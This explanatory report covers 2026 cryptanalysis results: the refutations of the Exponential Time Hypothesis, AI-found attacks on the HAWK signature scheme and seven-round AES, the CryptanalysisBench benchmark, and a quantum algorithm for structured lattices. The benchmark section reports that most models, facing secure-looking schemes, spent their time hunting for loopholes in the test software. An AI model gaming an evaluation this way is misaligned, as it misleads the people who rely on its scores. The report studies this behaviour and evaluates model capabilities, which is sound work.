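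Attacks on symmetric ciphers often need large amounts of data. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed an attack on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard before AES. The attacker needs both the plain and encrypted forms of about 2^43 blocks of text, or 70 terabytes, all encrypted under a single key. Matsui carried out the attack in a laboratory in 1994, but few users would encrypt that much known text under one key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys on a purpose-built machine.

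For quantum attacks the obstacle is hardware. Shor's factoring algorithm, for instance, passes every test against RSA except this one.

### Where matrix multiplication enters attack estimates

Matrix multiplication is more closely connected to security than sorting is, because many attacks end by solving a large system of linear equations. One example is the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large RSA numbers. It collects a great many relations between numbers, then solves equations modulo 2 to find a combination of them.

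Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues factored a 250-digit RSA number this way in 2020. They reported about 2,450 core-years of computing for the collection stage and 250 for solving the equations (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Nearly all the entries in the matrix were zero, and the fastest methods for such a matrix repeatedly multiply it by vectors rather than by another large matrix. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, therefore has little effect on the computing time.

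The exponent ω appears directly in estimates for algebraic attacks. The attacker describes a cipher or signature scheme by polynomial equations and treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, which gives a linear system with a large number N of unknowns. Analysts often estimate that solving this system takes N^ω steps. In an invented example with N = 2^50, Strassen's exponent of 2.81 gives about 2^140 steps, the new exponent of 2.25 gives 2^112.5, and an exponent of 2 gives 2^100, ignoring constant factors.

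Cautious designers often set ω to 2 in these formulas, so their estimates already assumed faster multiplication than the November 2026 proof shows to be possible. In theory, the new method weakens estimates that use Strassen's exponent more, though its constants may prevent any gain at practical matrix sizes. The proof that ω equals 9/4 does not set a minimum amount of computation for algebraic attacks, since attackers can avoid general matrix multiplication when most entries are zero. No published analysis has used the new exponent to recalculate the security of a deployed system.

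### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The Chinese news article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the puzzle with switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each. A setting of all the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the rule's three switches is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call the switches variables and the rules clauses. Ten variables have 1,024 possible settings, and each further variable doubles the number.

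By 2026 researchers had found ways to avoid trying all 2^n settings, but the best still took about 1.31^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring polynomial factors. An algorithm that took 1.01^n steps would have been a major advance but would not have refuted the hypothesis. A refutation has to show that 3-SAT can be solved in 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, though it could use a different algorithm for each c.

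OpenAI and Anthropic each found a single algorithm that does this. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and outside experts are now studying the proof. Anthropic released *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) the next day. Both algorithms also count how many settings satisfy the rules, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

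*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both algorithms take 2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))) steps, where the O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. The improvement over 2^n comes from the ratio log log n / √(log n), which shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the ratio is 1 at n = 65,536, so the formula offers no saving there. The ratio falls to three quarters at n = 2^64 and to one half at n = 2^256, a 78-digit number.

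Majdoddin (2026) explains the source of this slow progress in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Anthropic's algorithm first turns the formula into a network of K points, with a table of numbers at each point and a string of bits on the link between each pair. The number of solutions equals the sum of products of table entries over every possible choice of bits. The algorithm rewrites this sum as simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, merges points into groups, and applies the same method to the merged network.

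Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of points but divides the exponent, measured per bit on the links, by only about 1.4, so halving the exponent takes two levels. If the smallest network has 4 points, the next ones have 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4 billion. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin calculates that the exponent per bit must fall to about one ten-thousandth before the algorithm outperforms the best older ones.

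### How large an input would have to be

The day after the announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider worked out what this kind of growth means for OpenAI's algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he took the parameter choices and tests from OpenAI's paper and calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. OpenAI had not published that figure.

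OpenAI's paper refuting ETH contains two algorithms, and both run as exhaustive searches on every input that fits in any computer's memory. The algorithm in the main text tries every setting of the variables when the input has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The algorithm in Appendix D, which achieves the running time in the main theorem, does the same when the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

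Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds, but they are also too high to reach in practice. Majdoddin reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, the algorithm's bound in terms of clauses improves on exhaustive search only above 2^8000 clauses. The table lists this threshold with other published figures, which depend on the number of clauses per variable and on whether the baseline is exhaustive search or the best older algorithm. Majdoddin's figures are lower bounds or estimates because they leave out smaller terms in the running time.

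| Algorithm and inputs | Meaning of the threshold | Threshold | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Exhaustive search below it | 2^(10^10) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | Exhaustive search below it | 2^131071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| Anthropic | Faster than exhaustive search above it | 2^8000 clauses | Anthropic, as Majdoddin reports |
| Anthropic, five clauses per variable | Faster than exhaustive search above it | 2^275616 clauses | Szeider, as Majdoddin reports |
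| Anthropic, one clause per variable | Faster than the best older algorithm above it | 2^33858 clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, all 3-SAT formulas | Faster than the best older algorithm above it | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | Majdoddin |

These figures do not affect the refutation, because ETH concerns how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Szeider also read the formal statement that OpenAI reports as verified, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker running time than the paper's. According to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the formal version has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. Both running times are subexponential, so either version refutes ETH.

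### What the refutation changes in theory

Theorists had used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for 25 years to argue that other problems are hard. A typical theorem states that if ETH is true, no algorithm solves a certain scheduling or network problem in fewer than some number of steps. Brunner and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds, if not thousands, of such results. The proofs are still valid, but their premise is false, so they no longer show on their own that these problems are hard.

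Brunner and colleagues show that most of this work needs only a small repair. They use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In effect, it rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms divide the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any power of n, so they don't contradict it. If the hypothesis is true, many of the bounds that relied on ETH still hold, with an arbitrarily small loss. For one version of 3-SAT, for example, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49.

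The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. The Chinese article calls it an important step towards an answer, but it is still far from settling the question. Popular AI points out that 2^√n is subexponential but still grows faster than every polynomial, and the new running times are much longer than 2^√n when n is large.

### From 3-SAT to encryption

No widely used encryption system relies on ETH for its security. ETH could still have mattered indirectly, because an attacker can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula. The new algorithms work on every formula, including those that random keys produce.

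Translating the problem into a formula loses much of the gain, because the formula needs variables for the intermediate values of the calculation as well as for the secret. For example, a formula for the long multiplication of two unknown 1,024-bit primes, whose product is a known RSA number, needs more than a million variables just for the products of pairs of bits. The number field sieve works on the RSA number directly and already takes subexponential time, with an exponent that grows roughly like the cube root of the number's length. For RSA, the refutation therefore provides a slower method than the sieve, which cryptographers already use to choose key lengths.

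The same loss affects problems outside cryptography. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some problems that do inherit subexponential algorithms, such as Vertex Cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. If the chosen points must also form a connected network, a natural translation needs on the order of n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving, so the result is no longer subexponential. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that a faster 3-SAT algorithm carries over mainly through translations that keep the formula's size proportional to the size of the original problem. Its main result is a new way to transfer the gain to one problem where it did not follow directly.

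*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. The attacks run on ordinary computers, and CIRG describes them as "slightly subexponential-time". They are separate from Anthropic's November quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which does not break lattice cryptography either, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

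*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) gives one derivation of such an attack. The document lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart", a cryptographer. It starts with a version of structured learning with errors (LWE) whose secret contains only zeros and ones, then extends the method to other versions under stated conditions. The attack's running time depends on the theorem about networks that was used in the refutation.

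This attack passes more of the tests than most AI-found results. It concerns the same family of problems as ML-KEM, and it covers random instances. But it inherits the size thresholds of the 3-SAT algorithms, which, according to Smart's abstract, "preclude a concrete crossover", meaning a practical size at which the attack would overtake existing ones. The document offers a derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack. The result mainly affects long-term estimates. If designers kept increasing the dimension of such a lattice, security against ordinary computers would eventually grow slightly more slowly than exponentially.

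### How impractical attacks improve

The threshold at which an algorithm overtakes the best older ones applies to one version of it, and later versions can lower that threshold. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, lowered the thresholds of Anthropic's algorithm within three days of its release. For formulas with one clause per variable, the threshold fell from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For all 3-SAT formulas, Majdoddin's estimate of the threshold fell from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9).

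That is still hopeless in practice, since 2^420 is about 10^126 and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that better constants alone cannot close the gap, because no algorithm that merges points in Anthropic's grid arrangement can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, at least counting only the main term of the running time. A usable algorithm would need a different kind of construction. The limit does not cover OpenAI's algorithm, but Majdoddin's estimate for that one stays near 2^370,000 clauses even with plausible but unproven improvements.

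In the mid-1990s, the typical attack on lattices took time exponential in n log n, where n is the number of dimensions. By 2014, newer attacks took time exponential in n, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014). One of these was the first sieving algorithm, which Miklós Ajtai, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar published in 2001, but it was far too slow to compete with enumeration at any size that people could run. Other researchers kept improving sieving, and in 2019 a sieving program by Martin Albrecht, Léo Ducas and colleagues set new records in public lattice-breaking challenges. Designers of lattice encryption now base their security estimates largely on sieving.

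The same blog describes how early, incomplete ideas led to an attack on a famous system. In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced a method of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The method used ideal lattices, which are highly structured. In February 2014 the blog's author, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, pointed out weaknesses in the underlying lattice problems, and other researchers took the ideas much further. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) reports that a polynomial-time quantum attack now breaks Gentry's system with the usual choice of lattice, and that Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published details in 2025. The attack still needs a large quantum computer, but longer keys would do little to stop it.

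## AI-found attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a shortened cipher

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, which its designers withdrew from NIST's standardization process the next day. The other speeds up an attack on a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven, but still requires far too much computation to carry out. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that each discovery cost about $100,000 in model usage and that neither attack affects any system in use.

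### The missing step in the attack on HAWK

HAWK's designers submitted it in June 2023 to a NIST competition for signature schemes that resist quantum computers. It was one of 40 candidates in the first round and 14 in the second. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed it among the nine third-round candidates, of which it was the only one based on lattices. HAWK is fast, its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic, which suits small devices. NIST advanced it because of its performance but asked for further analysis of its security assumptions (quoted in Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026).

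Those assumptions were fairly new. HAWK starts from a very regular lattice and hides it with a secret transformation, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains. An attacker has to find a transformation that turns one lattice into the other, which is called the lattice isomorphism problem. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, which would halve HAWK's bits of security. They had no way to obtain such a symmetry from a HAWK public key, but Mythos Preview found a way to do it.

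The model ran as several agents that could read published papers, use mathematical software and send each other messages. One agent examined the central idea and dismissed it as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

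The table gives the estimated computation needed to recover a secret key before and after the attack was found. The first row comes from Anthropic. The other two come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), where the estimates for the larger sizes are counts of logic-gate operations.

| Version | Purpose | Earlier estimate | With the new attack |
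|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for cryptanalysts | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Lowest NIST security category | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Highest NIST security category | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-256 by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Anthropic's program is expected to recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Without that reduction, the same server would need about 28,000 years. HAWK-256's designers published it to give cryptanalysts a target they might be able to break, and nobody proposed it for real use.

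The attack makes the lattice problem smaller but still takes exponential time, so the two versions meant for use remain out of reach. At 10^18 operations a second, 2^108 operations would take about ten million years. The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice blocks that the attacker must search, but the estimates include other costs that do not halve, so HAWK-512 loses 28% of its bits of security and HAWK-1024 loses 37%. Anthropic's description of the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half is therefore a little loose.

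### Why the designers withdrew it

HAWK-512 is still impossible to break in practice, but it now falls well short of NIST's lowest security category, which it used to meet. That category requires an attack to be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimates takes about 2^143 gate operations. HAWK-1024 still meets the requirement, so the obvious fix is to use it where HAWK-512 would have been enough.

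That repair removes most of HAWK's appeal. According to the designers' website, a public key and signature together take up 1,579 bytes for HAWK-512 and 3,661 bytes for HAWK-1024. Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST had already chosen to standardize, needs 1,563 bytes at the lowest security category. HAWK had offered simpler arithmetic at about the same size, but after doubling it would be more than twice as large as Falcon.

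Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July, explaining that doubling the parameters or moving to more complex lattices would leave it uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn, which leaves eight candidates, none of them lattice-based. The attack does not apply to Falcon, which relies on a different problem, or to lattice cryptography in general.

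Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the team had pushed for efficiency knowing the risk and "went one step too far". Ducas thinks HAWK can still be used securely at larger sizes and that the attack does not discredit the mathematics behind it. Competitions like NIST's exist to find such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate, reached the fourth round of another competition before researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop.

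### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack improves on the 2^99 attack on seven-round AES that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013, which appears in Mouha's survey. Both attacks assume that the attacker can choose messages, have them encrypted under one unknown key and see the results. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe how the new attack uses a regularity in the cipher's substitution table to avoid a stage in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The replacement for that stage takes extra computation, so the gain from this change is less than 256-fold. Further optimizations bring the total to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts, which is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

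The attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages of 16 bytes each. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that sending them at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. The number of messages was already the largest requirement of the 2013 attack, and the new method speeds up a different part. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack is therefore no better overall when measured by its largest requirement. They also give a version that needs fewer messages but more memory, which reduces the largest of the three requirements (messages, time and memory) from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

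Full AES has three more rounds than the seven-round version, and each round makes an attack much harder. The best known attacks take about 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and, before this result, about 2^99 on seven. The new attack reduces the work for seven rounds but does not extend to eight, so the best attacks on the full cipher still take about 2^126 operations.

The result shows that an improvement of a few hundred times in attacks on one of the most studied ciphers went unnoticed for 13 years. It is weak evidence about the strength of the full ten-round cipher, because Anthropic's account describes work only on shortened versions.

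Academic cryptographers were working on the same idea. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, a public archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026). They also reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack by using the same part of the substitution table, and they remark that the usefulness of this part for this kind of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined". The paper presents three techniques and several applications, so they had probably begun well before the announcement. Their work makes the AI result less distinctive, but it also gives some independent support for the idea behind it.

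Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other shortened ciphers. The largest improvement was against LEA, an international standard for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that AES won, and improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic had not yet worked out all the limits of the LEA attack, including why some keys are harder to recover.

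### Finding an attack and trusting it

Anyone with a large server can check the attack on HAWK-256. The program takes a public key, recovers a working secret key and signs a message with it. NIST's reference software then accepts the signature, which it would not do if the attack were wrong. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction at the time of publication, but HAWK's designers confirmed the attack before withdrawing. The figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are less direct because they depend on a proof that the problem shrinks and a standard model of how much computation the smaller problem takes.

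Nobody can run the full AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested the whole method on a miniature cipher built like AES, with a 24-bit key, and recovered all eight keys they tried. They also recovered 50 keys out of 50 on real seven-round AES, but with two shortcuts. They used their knowledge of the key to pick out the rare pair of messages that an attacker would have to find among 2^105, and they calculated only the one table entry they needed instead of building the whole table.

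They also timed the basic operations of the old and new attacks on the same machine. Projected to full size, the new attack would be about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but about 115 times faster once they gave the old attack the same programming improvements. Some of the 360-fold gain therefore comes from better engineering of a known method.

The attack relies on a matching test that should almost never accept a wrong guess. A Lean proof confirms this for perfectly random data and a full-length test. But the attack shortens the test to save memory, and nobody has proved that wrong guesses produce random data. Nasr and Carlini state that their estimate of false matches rests on experiments, not on the formal proof.

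The model took about a week to develop the AES attack. Two researchers, Nasr and Carlini, then needed nearly a month, and several hundred hours, to become confident in it and write it up. Neither is a specialist in cryptography, so they had to learn much of the subject first, and specialists would presumably have been faster. The two stages may have cost about the same, since 400 hours at $250 an hour also comes to $100,000. But a company can run many more searches at once by paying for more computing, while few people can check a new attack on AES.

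The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering, considers this kind of checking the new bottleneck. He warns that models can produce real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. For an attack like the one on HAWK-256, others can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. For a claimed speed-up that nobody can run, a Lean proof can help, provided that an expert confirms it states the right theorem. Otherwise specialists have to read the argument until they are convinced, which is slow. Green was unsure how real the AES speed-up was because it existed only as an analysis on paper. The component timings remove some of that doubt, but they cannot show that the assembled attack would run as projected.

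### CryptanalysisBench

A benchmark released eight days earlier gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds than two chosen successes do. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 cryptographic algorithms, nearly all from four NIST competitions. The team came from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and three other universities. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 for which the team found no published attack fast enough to run, with four slow exceptions. Each second-tier scheme appears at full strength and in three weakened versions.

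The model receives a scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate machine holds the secret keys and answers only the requests that a real attacker could make. The benchmark then reruns the program against fresh keys, so a lucky answer or a leaked secret does not count. Where an attacker only has to tell two cases apart, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which pure guessing would do about once in a thousand attempts.

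Each model had two hours per task and two attempts, except in the last column, which shows a longer run of the strongest model. Mythos 5 is an updated version of Mythos Preview.

| Schemes | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known breaks | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| Weakened, easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
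| Weakened, medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Weakened, hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

The full-strength row is less alarming than it looks. In the two-hour runs, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength, and Fluri and colleagues traced ten of those breaks to bugs in the sample code. Two more exploited gaps in a written specification, and the other two exploited design flaws that were apparently new. In SpoC, a lightweight encryption scheme, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found that the way it handles empty messages exposes the entire key. In KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on keys, Mythos 5 found an attack that contradicts the designers' published security proof, which turned out to contain an error. NIST had eliminated both schemes years earlier.

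Flaws in the evaluator also inflate the scores for weakened versions. A language model helped design many of those versions, and some were broken in ways unrelated to the original scheme. Each model has eight or nine successes of this kind. When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for a loophole in the test software, while Opus 4.8 more often tried a real attack and then conceded.

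The models usually identified where to attack. Most failures came later, when they attempted too hard a goal or ran out of time turning a correct analysis into working code. Mythos 5's 16-hour run supports this reading. It solved 57 more weakened or full-strength tasks, and had already located the weakness in about 49 of them during the shorter run. The longer run also broke SIKE, which no model had managed in two hours, but most of the additional full-strength successes again exploited coding defects.

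Models may score well on known breaks partly because they remember the published attacks, which were probably in their training data. Fluri and colleagues tested this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on its core was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models recovered the secret when they could collect plenty of data, using simpler methods than the published attack. None reproduced that attack or succeeded with as little data as it needs.

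The benchmark also counts only attacks that finish within its limits, so the improvement on seven-round AES would score nothing. The team could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because safeguards in both models blocked the work. In a brief post on the benchmark and the two attacks, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called them early results but "definitely something to watch" (Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*).

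### Is this expert-level work?

Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Some outside cryptographers went further, including Cong Ling, who had worked on attacks against HAWK. He told NIST's public forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", in a message that Saarinen reproduces. AI had outdone Ling's group twice in a few weeks. In June the group had published an attack that would have broken HAWK in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of two AI models and found that one assumption was almost certainly false. When the dimension doubled from 8 to 16, a quantity that governs the attack's chance of success rose from about 242 to about 87,000, far too fast for the claimed running time. Anthropic then published a working attack found by AI.

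People closer to the HAWK attack credit the model with a smaller step. Daniël van Gent, whose theorem the attack completes, told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. Ducas counted three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. "The harder part is finding the right direction in the first place," Ducas said. Saarinen likewise notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. Green agrees that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, but finds this worrying because a more thorough use of familiar tools was enough. Green considers the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a small increment.

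These assessments are more compatible than they seem. The model completed an attack that several expert groups had nearly finished, which is expert work by ordinary standards, and it did so in 60 hours under someone who did not know the field. But in neither case did a model open a new line of attack, and the AIMer test suggests that this was still difficult for models in mid-2026. The claim that the AES work was almost entirely autonomous needs some qualification. In early runs the model concluded that there was nothing left to find, and it tried to switch to an easier cipher, but a researcher kept it on seven-round AES.

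AI systems may threaten security even if they only finish attacks that people have begun. Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up fairly well, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure with a secret way for the key's owner to reverse the computation, and people have found only a handful of suitable structures. Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones, such as RSA, to be certain that no good attack remains, and has more doubts about the newer lattice and code-based problems.

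## AI-found results on the mathematics of post-quantum encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is far faster than any earlier method on lattices with enormous structured parts. At the sizes used in practice, it is much slower than older attacks that are already impractical, so it breaks neither standard. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. These results are separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December without naming the algorithms.

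### The four papers

The table uses the page and theorem counts in 每日天使 (2026), in *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, a Chinese account of the release.

| Paper | Pages | Main theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | 283 | 81 |
| Finding short vectors is no harder than solving LWE | 114 | 24 |
| Equivalence of LWE and a short-vector problem when errors are small | 95 | 19 |
| Public-key encryption from a worst-case lattice problem | 49 | 8 |

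AI models also wrote Lean proofs of all 132 main theorems. A 12-core computer can check them in a little over an hour. As with OpenAI's October results, readers still have to judge whether the formal statements mean the same as those in the papers.

Cryptographers had a recent reason to want such a check. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have been a stronger result than Anthropic's. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had refuted it by 15 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). They proved that the algorithm itself could not work, even if Simon's analysis were corrected.

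The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called Anthropic's result "very significant" (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). According to 每日天使, he also thought it seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, describes the result as a new line of attack for researchers to explore. In the summer's work on HAWK and AES, by contrast, the model had improved or completed attacks that people had begun.

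### Structured and unstructured lattices

A computer describes a lattice with a table of numbers. In an unstructured lattice, the numbers are unrelated, so a scheme with 512 dimensions may need 512 × 512 = 262,144 of them. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum*, a beginner's guide, notes that lattices can do many of the jobs that elliptic curves do, though not always as efficiently. Designers add structure mainly to recover some of that efficiency.

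In a structured lattice, the table consists of square blocks, and only the first row of each block is stored because a fixed rule produces the others. In the lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, each new row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. A block that starts with (3, 1, 4, 2) continues with (−2, 3, 1, 4), then (−4, −2, 3, 1), then (−1, −4, −2, 3).

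Two numbers describe the size of such a lattice. The degree, n, is the length of a row within one block, which is 4 in this example. The rank, k, is the number of structured components. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has n = 256 and k = 2, so its table is a 2-by-2 grid of blocks. Four rows of 256 numbers, or 1,024 in all, replace the 262,144 numbers of an unstructured table. Computers can also multiply these blocks quickly with a variant of the fast Fourier transform.

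At the lowest security category, one key agreement takes 1,568 bytes with the structured scheme ML-KEM-512 and about 19,300 bytes with FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that NIST considered but did not select.

The same rule gives an attacker extra information. If a point belongs to the lattice, so does its shifted version, which means one short vector yields n short vectors of the same length. For years this seemed to help attackers very little. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as a generic one of the same size. Designers have based their security estimates on those attacks, although critics warned that someone might eventually find a way to use the symmetry.

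### What the quantum algorithm achieves

Anthropic's algorithm does use the symmetry. CIRG, a panel of cryptographers that Anthropic showed the results to on 16 November, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), ignoring less important factors. Here poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k² or 5k³.

For any fixed k, this running time is quasi-polynomial. A polynomial such as n³ has a constant exponent, while the exponent in n^(log n) grows with the logarithm of n. Quasi-polynomial time therefore eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. The table compares the three using base-2 logarithms and omits k and all constant factors, so it shows rates of growth, not the running time of any attack.

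| n | n³ (polynomial) | n^(log n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^27 | 2^81 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^60 | 2^400 | 2^1,048,576 |

When n doubles from 256 to 512, the exponential count grows by 256 bits, while the quasi-polynomial count grows by only 17. Cryptographers had expected attacks on structured lattices to take exponential time, even on quantum computers, so that doubling n would roughly double the bits of security. The new algorithm rules that out for the problems it covers.

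The algorithm solves some versions of Module-LWE and of Ring-LWE, the special case with k = 1. Its guarantees for random instances require small secrets, small errors and certain conditions on the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. It also solves some problems on NTRU lattices, another structured family.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken

The speed-up appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising the rank k. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks of 2, 3 and 4, and the number in each name is n times k. The new algorithm performs poorly at larger ranks because poly(k) is in the exponent. If poly(k) were k², for illustration, moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would quadruple the bits of security against the new algorithm but only about double them against the older attacks.

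FN-DSA, the planned NIST standard based on Falcon, does gain strength by raising n. Its two versions have n = 512 and n = 1,024. Ryan includes it among the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect, but adds that all these values of n are far smaller than the attack requires.

CIRG also estimated how many operations the attack would need at real sizes, with AI models helping to optimize it. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NIST's lowest security category corresponds to about 2^143 ordinary gate operations, so improvements would have to reduce the new attack's operations by a factor of more than 2^850 before it could weaken ML-KEM-512. By comparison, the attack on HAWK-512 reduced the operations needed to break that scheme by a factor of 2^42.

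In Anthropic's main paper, which has the word "galactic" in its title, parts of the computation for ML-KEM-512 would involve lattices with more than 2^10,400 dimensions, according to 每日天使. Nobody could write down even one vector from such a lattice.

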